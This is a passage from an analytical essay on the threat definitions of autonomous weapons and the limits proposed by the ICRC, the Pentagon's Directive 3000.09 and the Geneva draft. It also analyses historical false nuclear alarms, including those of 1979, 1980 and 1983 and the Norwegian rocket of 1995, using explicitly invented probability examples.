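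The comparison with people depends on what an autonomous weapon replaces, which is often something that involves no close human attention. Wood gives the example of clearing an enemy trench. Gunners who shell it make no new judgements about the people inside while they are firing, so an autonomous weapon confined to that trench for a short time arguably needs to make none either. If the army would otherwise have sent infantry, who might see a white flag, the same weapon could be the crueller choice.

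The comparison must also include how often people use each weapon. If troops with ordinary weapons make 100 attacks and choose the wrong target in 5 per cent of them, they hit five wrong targets. If troops with autonomous weapons choose wrongly in only 2 per cent but make 500 attacks, because each one is cheap and safe for them, they hit ten. These figures are invented, but the concern is realistic. Arkin himself says military robots are attractive partly because they let fewer soldiers do more and fight over a larger area.

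Wood uses anti-radiation missiles to distinguish unreliability from what he calls predictable misbehaviour. Such a missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has worked as expected, and Wood blames the commander's negligence. He would presumably say the same of a crew that released a Phalanx while a friendly aircraft was in its path.

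He is right about cases where the user knew, or should have known, what else would fit the weapon's definition of a threat. The missile's definition is so simple that any trained officer can see its limits. But even the designers of trained software may not know what else it will treat as a threat. The people using the weapon can compensate only for faults they understand, so it makes little sense to call a commander negligent for failing to predict such an error.

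### From the test range to the field

Critics object that a weapon may perform well in tests and much worse in war. Wood agrees that laboratory results are a poor guide, because a sandstorm, glare from snow or thick foliage can cause a sensor to fail that worked perfectly the day before. He answers that this is true of every weapon, and that competent users allow for it.

The Phalanx trials show that a test can also measure too little. In early trials the US Navy fired several kinds of missile at a retired destroyer carrying a prototype, and the gun shot down every one, according to NavWeaps, a naval history site. If everything that approached the ship was a missile, the trials could not have shown what the gun would do about chaff or a friendly aircraft. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, was almost 90 per cent successful but had sometimes misidentified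 friendly aircraft as potential threats. The percentage covers only the rockets it was right to shoot at, so a system that fired at everything in the sky could match it.

The Lieber Institute's article gives a reported error rate of 10 per cent for Lavender, the Israeli decision-support system that generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza. Lavender recommended targets and people approved the strikes, reportedly after about 20 seconds each, so the figure is not the error rate of an autonomous weapon. The article gives no error rate for analysts working without Lavender, so the figure cannot be used to tell whether the software made more mistakes than they would have.

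Arkin's paper, the American working paper and Wood's article also lack such a comparison. A useful one would give machines and soldiers the same task in the same kind of place, and count the wrong targets they attacked, the real threats they missed and the harmless people they encountered. The last count is the hardest to make for soldiers, because there is seldom a record of them holding their fire.

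United States (2019), a working paper, argues that the new technologies could help armies investigate and report possible violations. Designers could have a weapon store every object it rejected as well as every one it attacked. Investigators would still need outside evidence of what those objects were, because the weapon's own records would list the flour lorry as a troop carrier.

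## The view that strict limits on use can make threat definitions safe enough

An army that cannot improve a weapon's threat definition can still choose where, when and against what to use the weapon. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a shepherd steps on it, but few shepherds will step on one behind a fence that people watch and repair. People who favour strict limits accept that no threat definition fits every case, so they try to limit each weapon's use to the cases its definition fits.

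The number of harmless objects a weapon can be expected to attack is the number it encounters multiplied by the share that fit its target profile. Halving either one halves the expected mistakes. Limits on use reduce the number of encounters, while better software reduces the share that fit the profile. Shortening a mission is usually much easier than working out what else gives off as much heat as a tank.

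The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants a treaty to restrict the types of target, the area and duration of use, the number of attacks, and use where civilians are present, and to require supervision as far as feasible.

### The type of target

Under the ICRC's proposal, autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and tanks. This would avoid most cases in which a target's legal status changes after someone has activated the weapon, such as a hotel that troops occupy one day and leave the next. But armies could not use these weapons against bridges or requisitioned lorries.

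The rule restricts what people may aim at, but other things can still fit the profile. The army meant its drone to attack troop carriers, which are military by nature, but the drone's profile also fitted the flour lorry. The rule protects the lorry driver only if somebody checks what else the profile fits. The rule also doesn't help with facts that a target's type doesn't reveal, such as whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender.

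### Area and duration

Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour enter the area where that drone is searching, and one in twenty fits its profile. In half an hour the drone meets five of them, and the chance that at least one fits is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). Over two hours the chance is 64 per cent, and over twelve hours it is more than 99 per cent. Widening the area also raises the chance, because doubling the search radius quadruples the number of vehicles the drone meets if traffic is equally dense everywhere.

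A short mission also leaves less time for the facts to change. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 kilometres an hour a tank could have gone 10 kilometres, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres that nobody has checked for other vehicles. A commander who confines the search to one square kilometre avoids that risk, but most of the tanks may escape.

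Neither limit protects something harmless that is already there when the system starts. Even if the warship's crew switches on the gun for only two minutes, the gun has plenty of time to shoot down the friendly jet.

A weapon can also leave its permitted area without detecting it. Its computer calculates its position from satellite signals or other measurements, which are also proxies. An enemy who transmits false signals could lead the weapon over a village while its computer still places it above the battlefield. The ICRC lists such "spoofing" as one reason autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

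### The number of attacks

A cap on attacks limits the damage from a bad threat definition but doesn't make any single attack more accurate. The drone had a 31 per cent chance of hitting a troop carrier on the road full of fleeing families. It would probably hit a civilian vehicle if allowed one attack, and about seven if allowed ten. A cap is most useful if someone inspects the result of each attack before allowing the next, because the drone applies the same profile every time and will otherwise repeat its mistake.

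The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar limit. The ICRC explains that a weapon that releases smaller munitions is exempt from the ban only if it carries fewer than ten of them, and each can find a single target object and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself.

Caps on the number of attacks suit weapons that search for targets better than they suit weapons that defend something. If a ship's gun has to stop after three attacks, a fourth missile will get through.

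### The absence of civilians

The most powerful limit is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, because then even a weapon with the crudest target profile cannot hit one. The ICRC reports that armies already observe this limit with most of their autonomous weapons, sometimes by putting up barriers. It would rule out using these weapons in most urban fighting.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk, and so would friendly forces, including the pilot of the jet. Someone must also confirm that no civilians are present. If an army uses a heat camera to check, it needs a second definition, of what counts as a sign of civilians, and the camera will miss a family sheltering in a cellar. Civilians may also arrive after the check.

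States have tried this approach with landmines. A 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could remain active. Most states soon decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them. The ICRC cites this history in support of banning autonomous weapons that target people, instead of only restricting them.

The comparison is imperfect because a mine can go on working for years after the army that maintained the fence has left, whereas a drone comes down when its fuel runs out. Limits on duration should therefore be easier to enforce for drones, and the length of time mines stay active is one of the main reasons they kill so many civilians.

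### Supervision and the power to stop

The other limits make unforeseen cases rarer, but only a supervisor can deal with one when it arises, because she may know something the threat definition leaves out. The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. A self-destruct timer does not prevent a wrong attack before the time runs out.

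A supervisor needs a working radio link and enough time to use it. If one officer watches 20 drones and each finds a match every ten minutes, she has an average of 30 seconds per match. The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions. If an army could feasibly use a slower weapon that leaves time to intervene, the law may require it to do so. This argument is weak for a ship under missile attack, because nothing slower would work.

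### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. To do so, users would have to know how the weapon's sensors work, what its target profile is and what could go wrong where they plan to use it. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning are likely to fail this test. Some swarms are also likely to fail it, because interactions between the drones can produce behaviour that a commander can forecast only as a range of probabilities.

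A predictable weapon can still have a bad threat definition. Anyone can read the three conditions in the warship's program, and a crew that thought about low-flying jets would know how the gun would respond to one. The ban would help because the crew could not lawfully switch the gun on without considering what else flies in the area.

The ban might also exclude the more accurate of two weapons. Suppose that among 400 civilian vehicles, a trained program would wrongly match about two, and the simple profile of length and heat about 20. Nobody could say in advance which two the program would match, or why. Artillery gunners also work with probabilities, but their shells scatter in a known pattern around a point they have chosen, while a recognition program's errors depend on whatever passes in front of its camera.

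The other ban, on weapons that target people, would remove the target profiles that fit worst. The ICRC argues that such bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. It may already be late for a ban on weapons that target people. Just Security recounts a 2021 United Nations report on the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that forces in Libya used, without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes.

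### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, leaves most of these choices to commanders. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how people use the weapon.

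The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the area and period that its commander intends, or else to stop or request further input from an operator. But the commander decides the size of the area and the length of the period, and the directive does not require the area to be free of civilians.

The main safeguard in the US policy is a review. According to the Department of Defense, the 2023 revision requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Breaking Defense found that the revision exempted some supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. The US therefore treats weapons that target people as more dangerous, as the ICRC does, but it requires a review where the ICRC wants a ban. A review can catch a bad threat definition before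 anyone uses it, but only if a reviewer thinks of a harmless object that fits the definition.

These rules may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews to follow. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the new version appeared in time. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

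The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage stating that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

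According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI supplier Anthropic refused in February and March 2026 to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures against it.

### The Geneva draft

A group of government experts in Geneva has been working on rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's provisional draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains weaker versions of most of the ICRC's limits.

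| Limit | ICRC's proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Any lawful target, with senior review of certain weapons | Limits on types of target; "military objects" only |
| Area and duration | Limits on both | Whatever the commander intends | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter |
| Number of attacks | A limit | No set limit | A limit |
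| Civilians | None present | No requirement that they be absent | Restrictions to make harm to them less likely |
| Supervision | As far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

In the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires these limits and two other measures. People must operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The weapon must also be unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during an attack. This second measure would stop a weapon from changing the threat definition that people had approved, but it would not correct a definition that was wrong from the start.

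Under the draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has set the target's parameters, so the designer who wrote "fast, low and inbound" was not choosing the friendly jet as a target.

Much depends on the draft's exact wording. It says states "should" take these measures, not that they "must". A weapon needs timely deactivation "and/or" a way to disable itself, so one that nobody can recall would qualify if it eventually destroyed itself. "Military objects" could exclude people altogether or could simply mean lawful targets. Another part of the draft asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations and to reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output against other evidence. Smith pointed out that simulations include only what their designers have thought to model.

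Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether the instrument should be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so even states that oppose a treaty did not block the elements.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November to decide what to do with this work. Anews reports that they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

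Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. They had wide support. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

The case for binding rules is partly about timing. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that states had already identified what a treaty should contain. It called for a one-year mandate to negotiate the treaty before armies came to depend on the weapons. The ICRC adds that states interpret existing law differently, so a new treaty would give them a common understanding of the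 limits. Binding limits would also be harder to abandon during a war, when a commander who finds too few targets will want to widen the search area or keep the drone up for longer.

The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to RTS. Activists accuse them of wanting to develop such weapons without restrictions. The American delegation has long argued that the right amount of human judgement depends on context. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient, and India has called a binding treaty premature. Governments also worry about giving up a weapon that their rivals keep, and the ICRC acknowledges that this is why military powers have been reluctant to renounce anti-personnel mines.

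The argument from context is a good one against fixing the same number of hours or kilometres for every weapon, but the ICRC's proposal would require limits on area and duration without setting their size. The American objection has more force against the proposal's ban on use around civilians, which is much less flexible. It is harder to judge whether a treaty would be worth having without the main military powers. The number of mine victims fell greatly after the 1997 ban, although several of those powers never joined it.

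### Nuclear weapons and the system upstream

Rules for autonomous weapons may not cover a bad threat definition in the software that supplies the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The ICRC's proposals leave out decision-support systems, so their limits would not apply to a program that recommends a target to a pilot.

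They would not apply to nuclear early warning either, and most of them would be useless there. An early-warning system has to watch a huge area at all hours, so nobody can make it safer by narrowing the area or running it for less time. It also carries out no attacks that a treaty could cap. Only supervision remains, so governments have made promises about who takes the final decision.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment that did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. It would usefully rule out a machine that launched missiles by itself, but it would not have prevented the false alarm at Thule, where people already controlled every decision.

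An earlier American commitment also covers steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers the assessment of a warning. This puts a person between the computer and the president, but it does not change the definition of a threat.

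Fail-safe reviews could address the threat definition itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged every nuclear-armed state to examine its weapons, command systems and warning systems for ways an accident, a cyberattack or a false warning could lead to nuclear use. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. In 2021 Congress ordered a new one that included the warning system.

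Reviewers with access to the warning software could ask which harmless events would meet its conditions. If the designers of the Thule system had asked an astronomer, they might well have learned that the moon would meet theirs. The reviewers' list would still be incomplete, and outsiders would find it hard to judge how thorough the reviewers had been because governments keep most of the details secret.

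Reviewers can do more if they also assume that some false report will get through for a reason nobody has listed. They could then check whether a second kind of sensor has to confirm the first. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If both feed a program that uses the same wrong description of a missile, a single event could cause both false alarms, and the joint rate could be close to one day in 1,000. Reviewers could also ask how long officers have to look for other evidence, and whether the war plans allow a launch on warning. They can recommend changing those plans, but the president would decide.

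## What false nuclear alarms show about rare errors and human doubt

Even if a nuclear early-warning system mistook only one harmless event in a million for an attack, whether a government should trust it would depend on how many harmless events it examines and on the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur.

### One false match in a million

A hypothetical system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches, test flights and sunlit clouds. One harmless event in a million meets its definition of a threat. The system never misses a real attack, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

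On average this system gives 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century, and 0.001 true alarms a year, or one every thousand years. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 per cent. Over 50 years the system examines 500,000 harmless events, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

About 91 per cent of alarms come from harmless events, even though only one harmless event in a million causes an alarm. An officer who hears that the system is wrong once in a million times may mistake that figure for the chance that the alarm in front of her is false, and so think the alarm is almost certainly real.

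Better engineering would help her. If the threat definition matched only one in ten million harmless events, half of all alarms would be real. For 99 per cent to be real, that rate would have to fall to about one in a billion. The engineers' task is harder in peacetime because attacks are less likely. If the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of the original system's alarms are real.

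It would also be very hard to show that a system was this good. After *n* harmless events without a false alarm, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless events without a false alarm, or 300 years at 10,000 events a year.

The real American system had far more false alarms than the invented one. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, cites counts from a Senate report. In 1979 and 1980, between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year led American command posts to hold a conference call about a possible missile. Fewer than 100 a year looked as though they might threaten North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five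 occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when officers went further and called a "threat assessment conference" of senior commanders. Podvig thinks the auditors were wrong about one of the five. A conference is still far short of a launch, but even four in eight months is about 600 times the invented rate of one a century.

### When an alarm justifies acting

A 9 per cent chance of attack is too low to justify some responses and more than enough to justify others. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *C* the cost of acting when it is not, and *D* the cost of holding back when it is. Leaders who act can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *C*, and leaders who hold back can expect to lose *p* × *D*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

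*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

If wrongly launching and wrongly holding back are equally bad, leaders should launch only when the chance of attack is above 50 per cent. In the invented example *p* is 1 in 11, so a launch would make sense only if wrongly holding back were more than ten times as bad as wrongly launching.

*D* is easy to overestimate because it covers only what a country under attack loses by waiting to launch, such as missiles destroyed in their silos or leaders killed before they can give an order. It excludes the terrible damage from warheads already on their way, which the country's own missiles cannot stop. A country with submarines that can retaliate days later loses relatively little by waiting. *C*, by contrast, is the harm from a nuclear war that nobody had started.

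Supporters of launch on warning can reply that an enemy who expects hesitation is more likely to attack. That is a much stronger reason to let the enemy believe a launch is possible than to launch after an alarm, because by then the threat of a launch has either deterred the enemy or failed to.

By the same rule, even a very small chance of attack justifies steps that people can reverse. If sending bomber crews to their aircraft does 1 unit of harm, and leaving them in their quarters during a real attack does 1,000, then a chance of about 0.1 per cent is enough to send them. But the other side may notice such steps. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and the official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

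### Why a second sensor may add little

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the first helps much less if both rely on the same wrong description of a missile, and even a small overlap in their mistakes matters. If each sensor mistook one harmless event in a million for a missile, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same event only once in a trillion.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the events that fool one sensor also fool the other. Both sensors will then be wrong about one event in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often as independence implies. The second sensor cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, rather than the factor of a million promised by the engineers who assumed independence.

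The number of mistakes two sensors share is also hard to measure. At 10,000 events a year, the pair in this example would give a joint false alarm only once in 10,000 years. Its designers would therefore have to work out the overlap by thinking of harmless events that could fool both sensors, and they could easily miss one.

Paul Scharre similarly argues in *Army of None* that soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, but every copy of an autonomous weapon's program has the same flaws, so a situation that fools one weapon can fool all of them at once. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 command posts of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and staff at all the others recognised the order as a mistake. If copies of one program had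 been in charge of those posts, they would probably all have responded the same way, whether right or wrong.

People can fail together too, especially if they follow the same checklist. Thirty officers who had identical instructions and weren't allowed to question them would tend to make the same mistake, much as 30 copies of a program would.

### Four alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, and at two other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. According to GAO, test data had got into the computers that handled live warnings. The first press reports blamed an employee for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

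The test data simulated a realistic attack, so nothing on the officers' screens gave them reason to doubt it. They checked the raw data from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, and checked with radars around the country. Neither showed any missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At 2.25 a.m. in Washington, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes an officer had ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the display cleared, but it then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles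 and, shortly afterwards, 220 land-based ones that had "already impacted", although no missiles had landed.

The command posts were by then convinced that the data were wrong, yet at 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Podvig finds this hard to explain. The call set off further steps, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

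Investigators blamed a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message that gave the number of attacking missiles, normally zero. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June, after NORAD had restored the same computer configuration to look for the fault, false attacks appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. The chip does not explain all the false readings, because one display that day showed six missiles, and another had briefly shown 9,000 on 28 May.

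The "3 a.m. phone call" probably belongs to June 1980 as well. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour of the call better, because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

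On 26 September 1983, shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled an American missile launch, and within minutes they had signalled five. The satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space, partly to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the satellite command centre, reported the alarm as false.

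In the last case, the object was a real rocket. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from that site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Forden writes that to Russian radar operators, its flight resembled that of an American missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the announcement probably never reached the radar station.

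President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for consulting his commanders and authorising the first step towards a launch. Forden accepts Yeltsin's account and describes Russia as briefly poised to attack the United States. Podvig doubts the account because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later.

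### Which alarms a more reliable system would have prevented

| Alarm | What caused it | Kind of failure | What counted against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in the live warning computers | Wrong input | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 1980 | A faulty chip altered numbers in messages | Broken part, with too few software checks | Sensors showed no missiles, and the displays disagreed |
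| September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Threat definition fitted a harmless event | Five missiles made an implausible first strike, and nobody could see a launch in the satellite pictures |
| January 1995 | A research rocket | Threat definition fitted a harmless object | Norway had announced the launch, and satellites showed no wider attack |

A system without malfunctions or handling errors would have avoided the two American alarms but not the Norwegian one, in which the radar correctly tracked a rocket that flew like a missile. The 1983 case is less clear-cut. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview with Petrov, attributes the alarm to a satellite malfunction, and an official commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult light. But the satellite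 had detected real light, and the mistake was to treat that kind of light as the flame of a rocket, which is a fault in the threat definition.

Less famous alarms divide in the same way. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar station, showing his system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. All the higher command centres received a warning of an attack from China, and one of them cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. That was a procedural error, much like the American one of November 1979. The October 1979 alarm on GAO's list came from a radar that misidentified a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States.

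GAO's auditors made the same distinction between causes. They thought NORAD could prevent a repeat of the failures of November 1979 and June 1980, and NORAD built a separate test centre for 16 million dollars to keep test data away from the live computers. But the auditors warned that false readings of real objects could recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

In the two American cases, people made up for the faulty displays by checking other instruments. A program could have done that too, if its designers had made it compare the number of missiles in each outgoing message with the number the sensors had detected. In 1983 and 1995, the useful facts were about what people were likely to do. Petrov had an idea of how the Americans would begin a war, and the Norwegians had written to say what they were planning.

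### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov explained his doubt by saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He had often heard that an American attack would be massive.

His reasoning can be written using Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the earlier odds of an attack by the probability of seeing the evidence in a real attack, divided by the probability of seeing it in a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the tense autumn of 1983 a Soviet officer put the yearly chance of an American attack at 1 in 100, and that his system gave one false alarm a century. When the siren sounded, the odds of a real attack would be even. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would open with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds become 1 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5),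 or 1 to 50, and the chance of a real attack falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Ground radar could add to this only later, because it can't detect missiles until they rise above the horizon. In the first minutes, an officer would expect a blank screen whether or not an attack was under way. After that, a blank screen is strong evidence against an attack. If the radars would miss a real attack only 1 time in 100, and would almost always show nothing during a false alarm, the odds of an attack fall from 1:50 to about 1:5,000.

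Petrov did not remember being nearly so sure. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50" when he had to decide, and he told TIME that the satellites had reported the launches with the highest degree of certainty. If he put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent after counting the missiles, he must have started with a much higher estimate. He could still have been right to call the alarm false, because at even odds restraint is the better choice under the rule for acting whenever mistakenly starting a war is worse than mistakenly waiting.

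According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was also a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the programs of this warning system, which had entered service before it was fully ready. The human doubt people admire in him was therefore partly a specialist's knowledge of how his own program could go wrong. An officer who had only learned to operate the system might have trusted the computer more.

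In 1983 Petrov was in effect using his own definition of a threat, that a real attack would begin with many missiles, and it happened to give the right answer when sunlight on clouds caused the alarm. The number of missiles is a useful clue only if the enemy really would begin with many. In 1995 the Russians would have expected a single rocket if the Americans had planned to blind their radars first. In November 1979 the screens showed the enormous attack that officers had prepared for, so Petrov's reasoning would have made the false alarm look more real. Forden suggests that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches in 1983, the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake.

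### Why the good record is weak evidence

People rejected all four famous alarms, but four successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if people recognised only 47 per cent of false alarms, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of recognising four in a row.

The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. If 100 worlds each had four false alarms, and people had a 90 per cent chance of correctly rejecting each one, about 66 worlds would get through all four. With a 50 per cent chance, only about six would. Historians in those six worlds would find the same perfect record as historians in the 66, and might praise human judgement as highly.

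Records can also mislead in the other direction, because people write little about alarms that staff dismiss at once. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the false messages its equipment produced two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980, false missiles appeared on one screen for six seconds, and no command post called a conference. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

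In the American false alarms, officers had several minutes and a second source of information, which helped them avoid a mistaken launch. An article from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Russia argues that the most important function of the American warning satellites has been to show that nobody had launched missiles. Without the satellites, the officers of November 1979 would have had to wait longer for radar while realistic test data filled their screens. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave officers far less time than one from Siberia.

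The second source could have misled the officers by coincidence. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, points out that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The training launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real launches while the displays showed 200 missiles. Sagan also thinks a political crisis would have made officers jumpier.

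The June alarms show that people can keep following procedure even when they have good evidence that an alarm is false. Officers had direct data from some of the sensors, and NORAD told them repeatedly that there was no attack. Strategic Air Command nevertheless sounded its alarm again on 6 June, three days after everyone had learned that the system was producing false messages, and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after that day's conference call ended. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He thinks it might have helped if the checklist had let officers say that they did not trust the machine and could not explain its behaviour.

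Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but argued that the people who read the data would leave no chance of an irreversible step. Congress's auditors later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985), and a summary, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, adds that false events continued after the repairs. Brown was right about June 1980, since nobody launched anything. But bomber crews started their engines because of a number that no sensor had produced, which suggests that people were a good safeguard against a launch but did not reliably prevent the early preparations for one.

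### Launch on warning and the Soviet alternative

BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate with nuclear weapons against an attack like the one on Petrov's screen, and that he decided not to pass the warning on. Podvig, however, writes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov then reported that he thought it was false. He adds that several higher command centres still had to assess the alarm, and that none is known to have been preparing to act.

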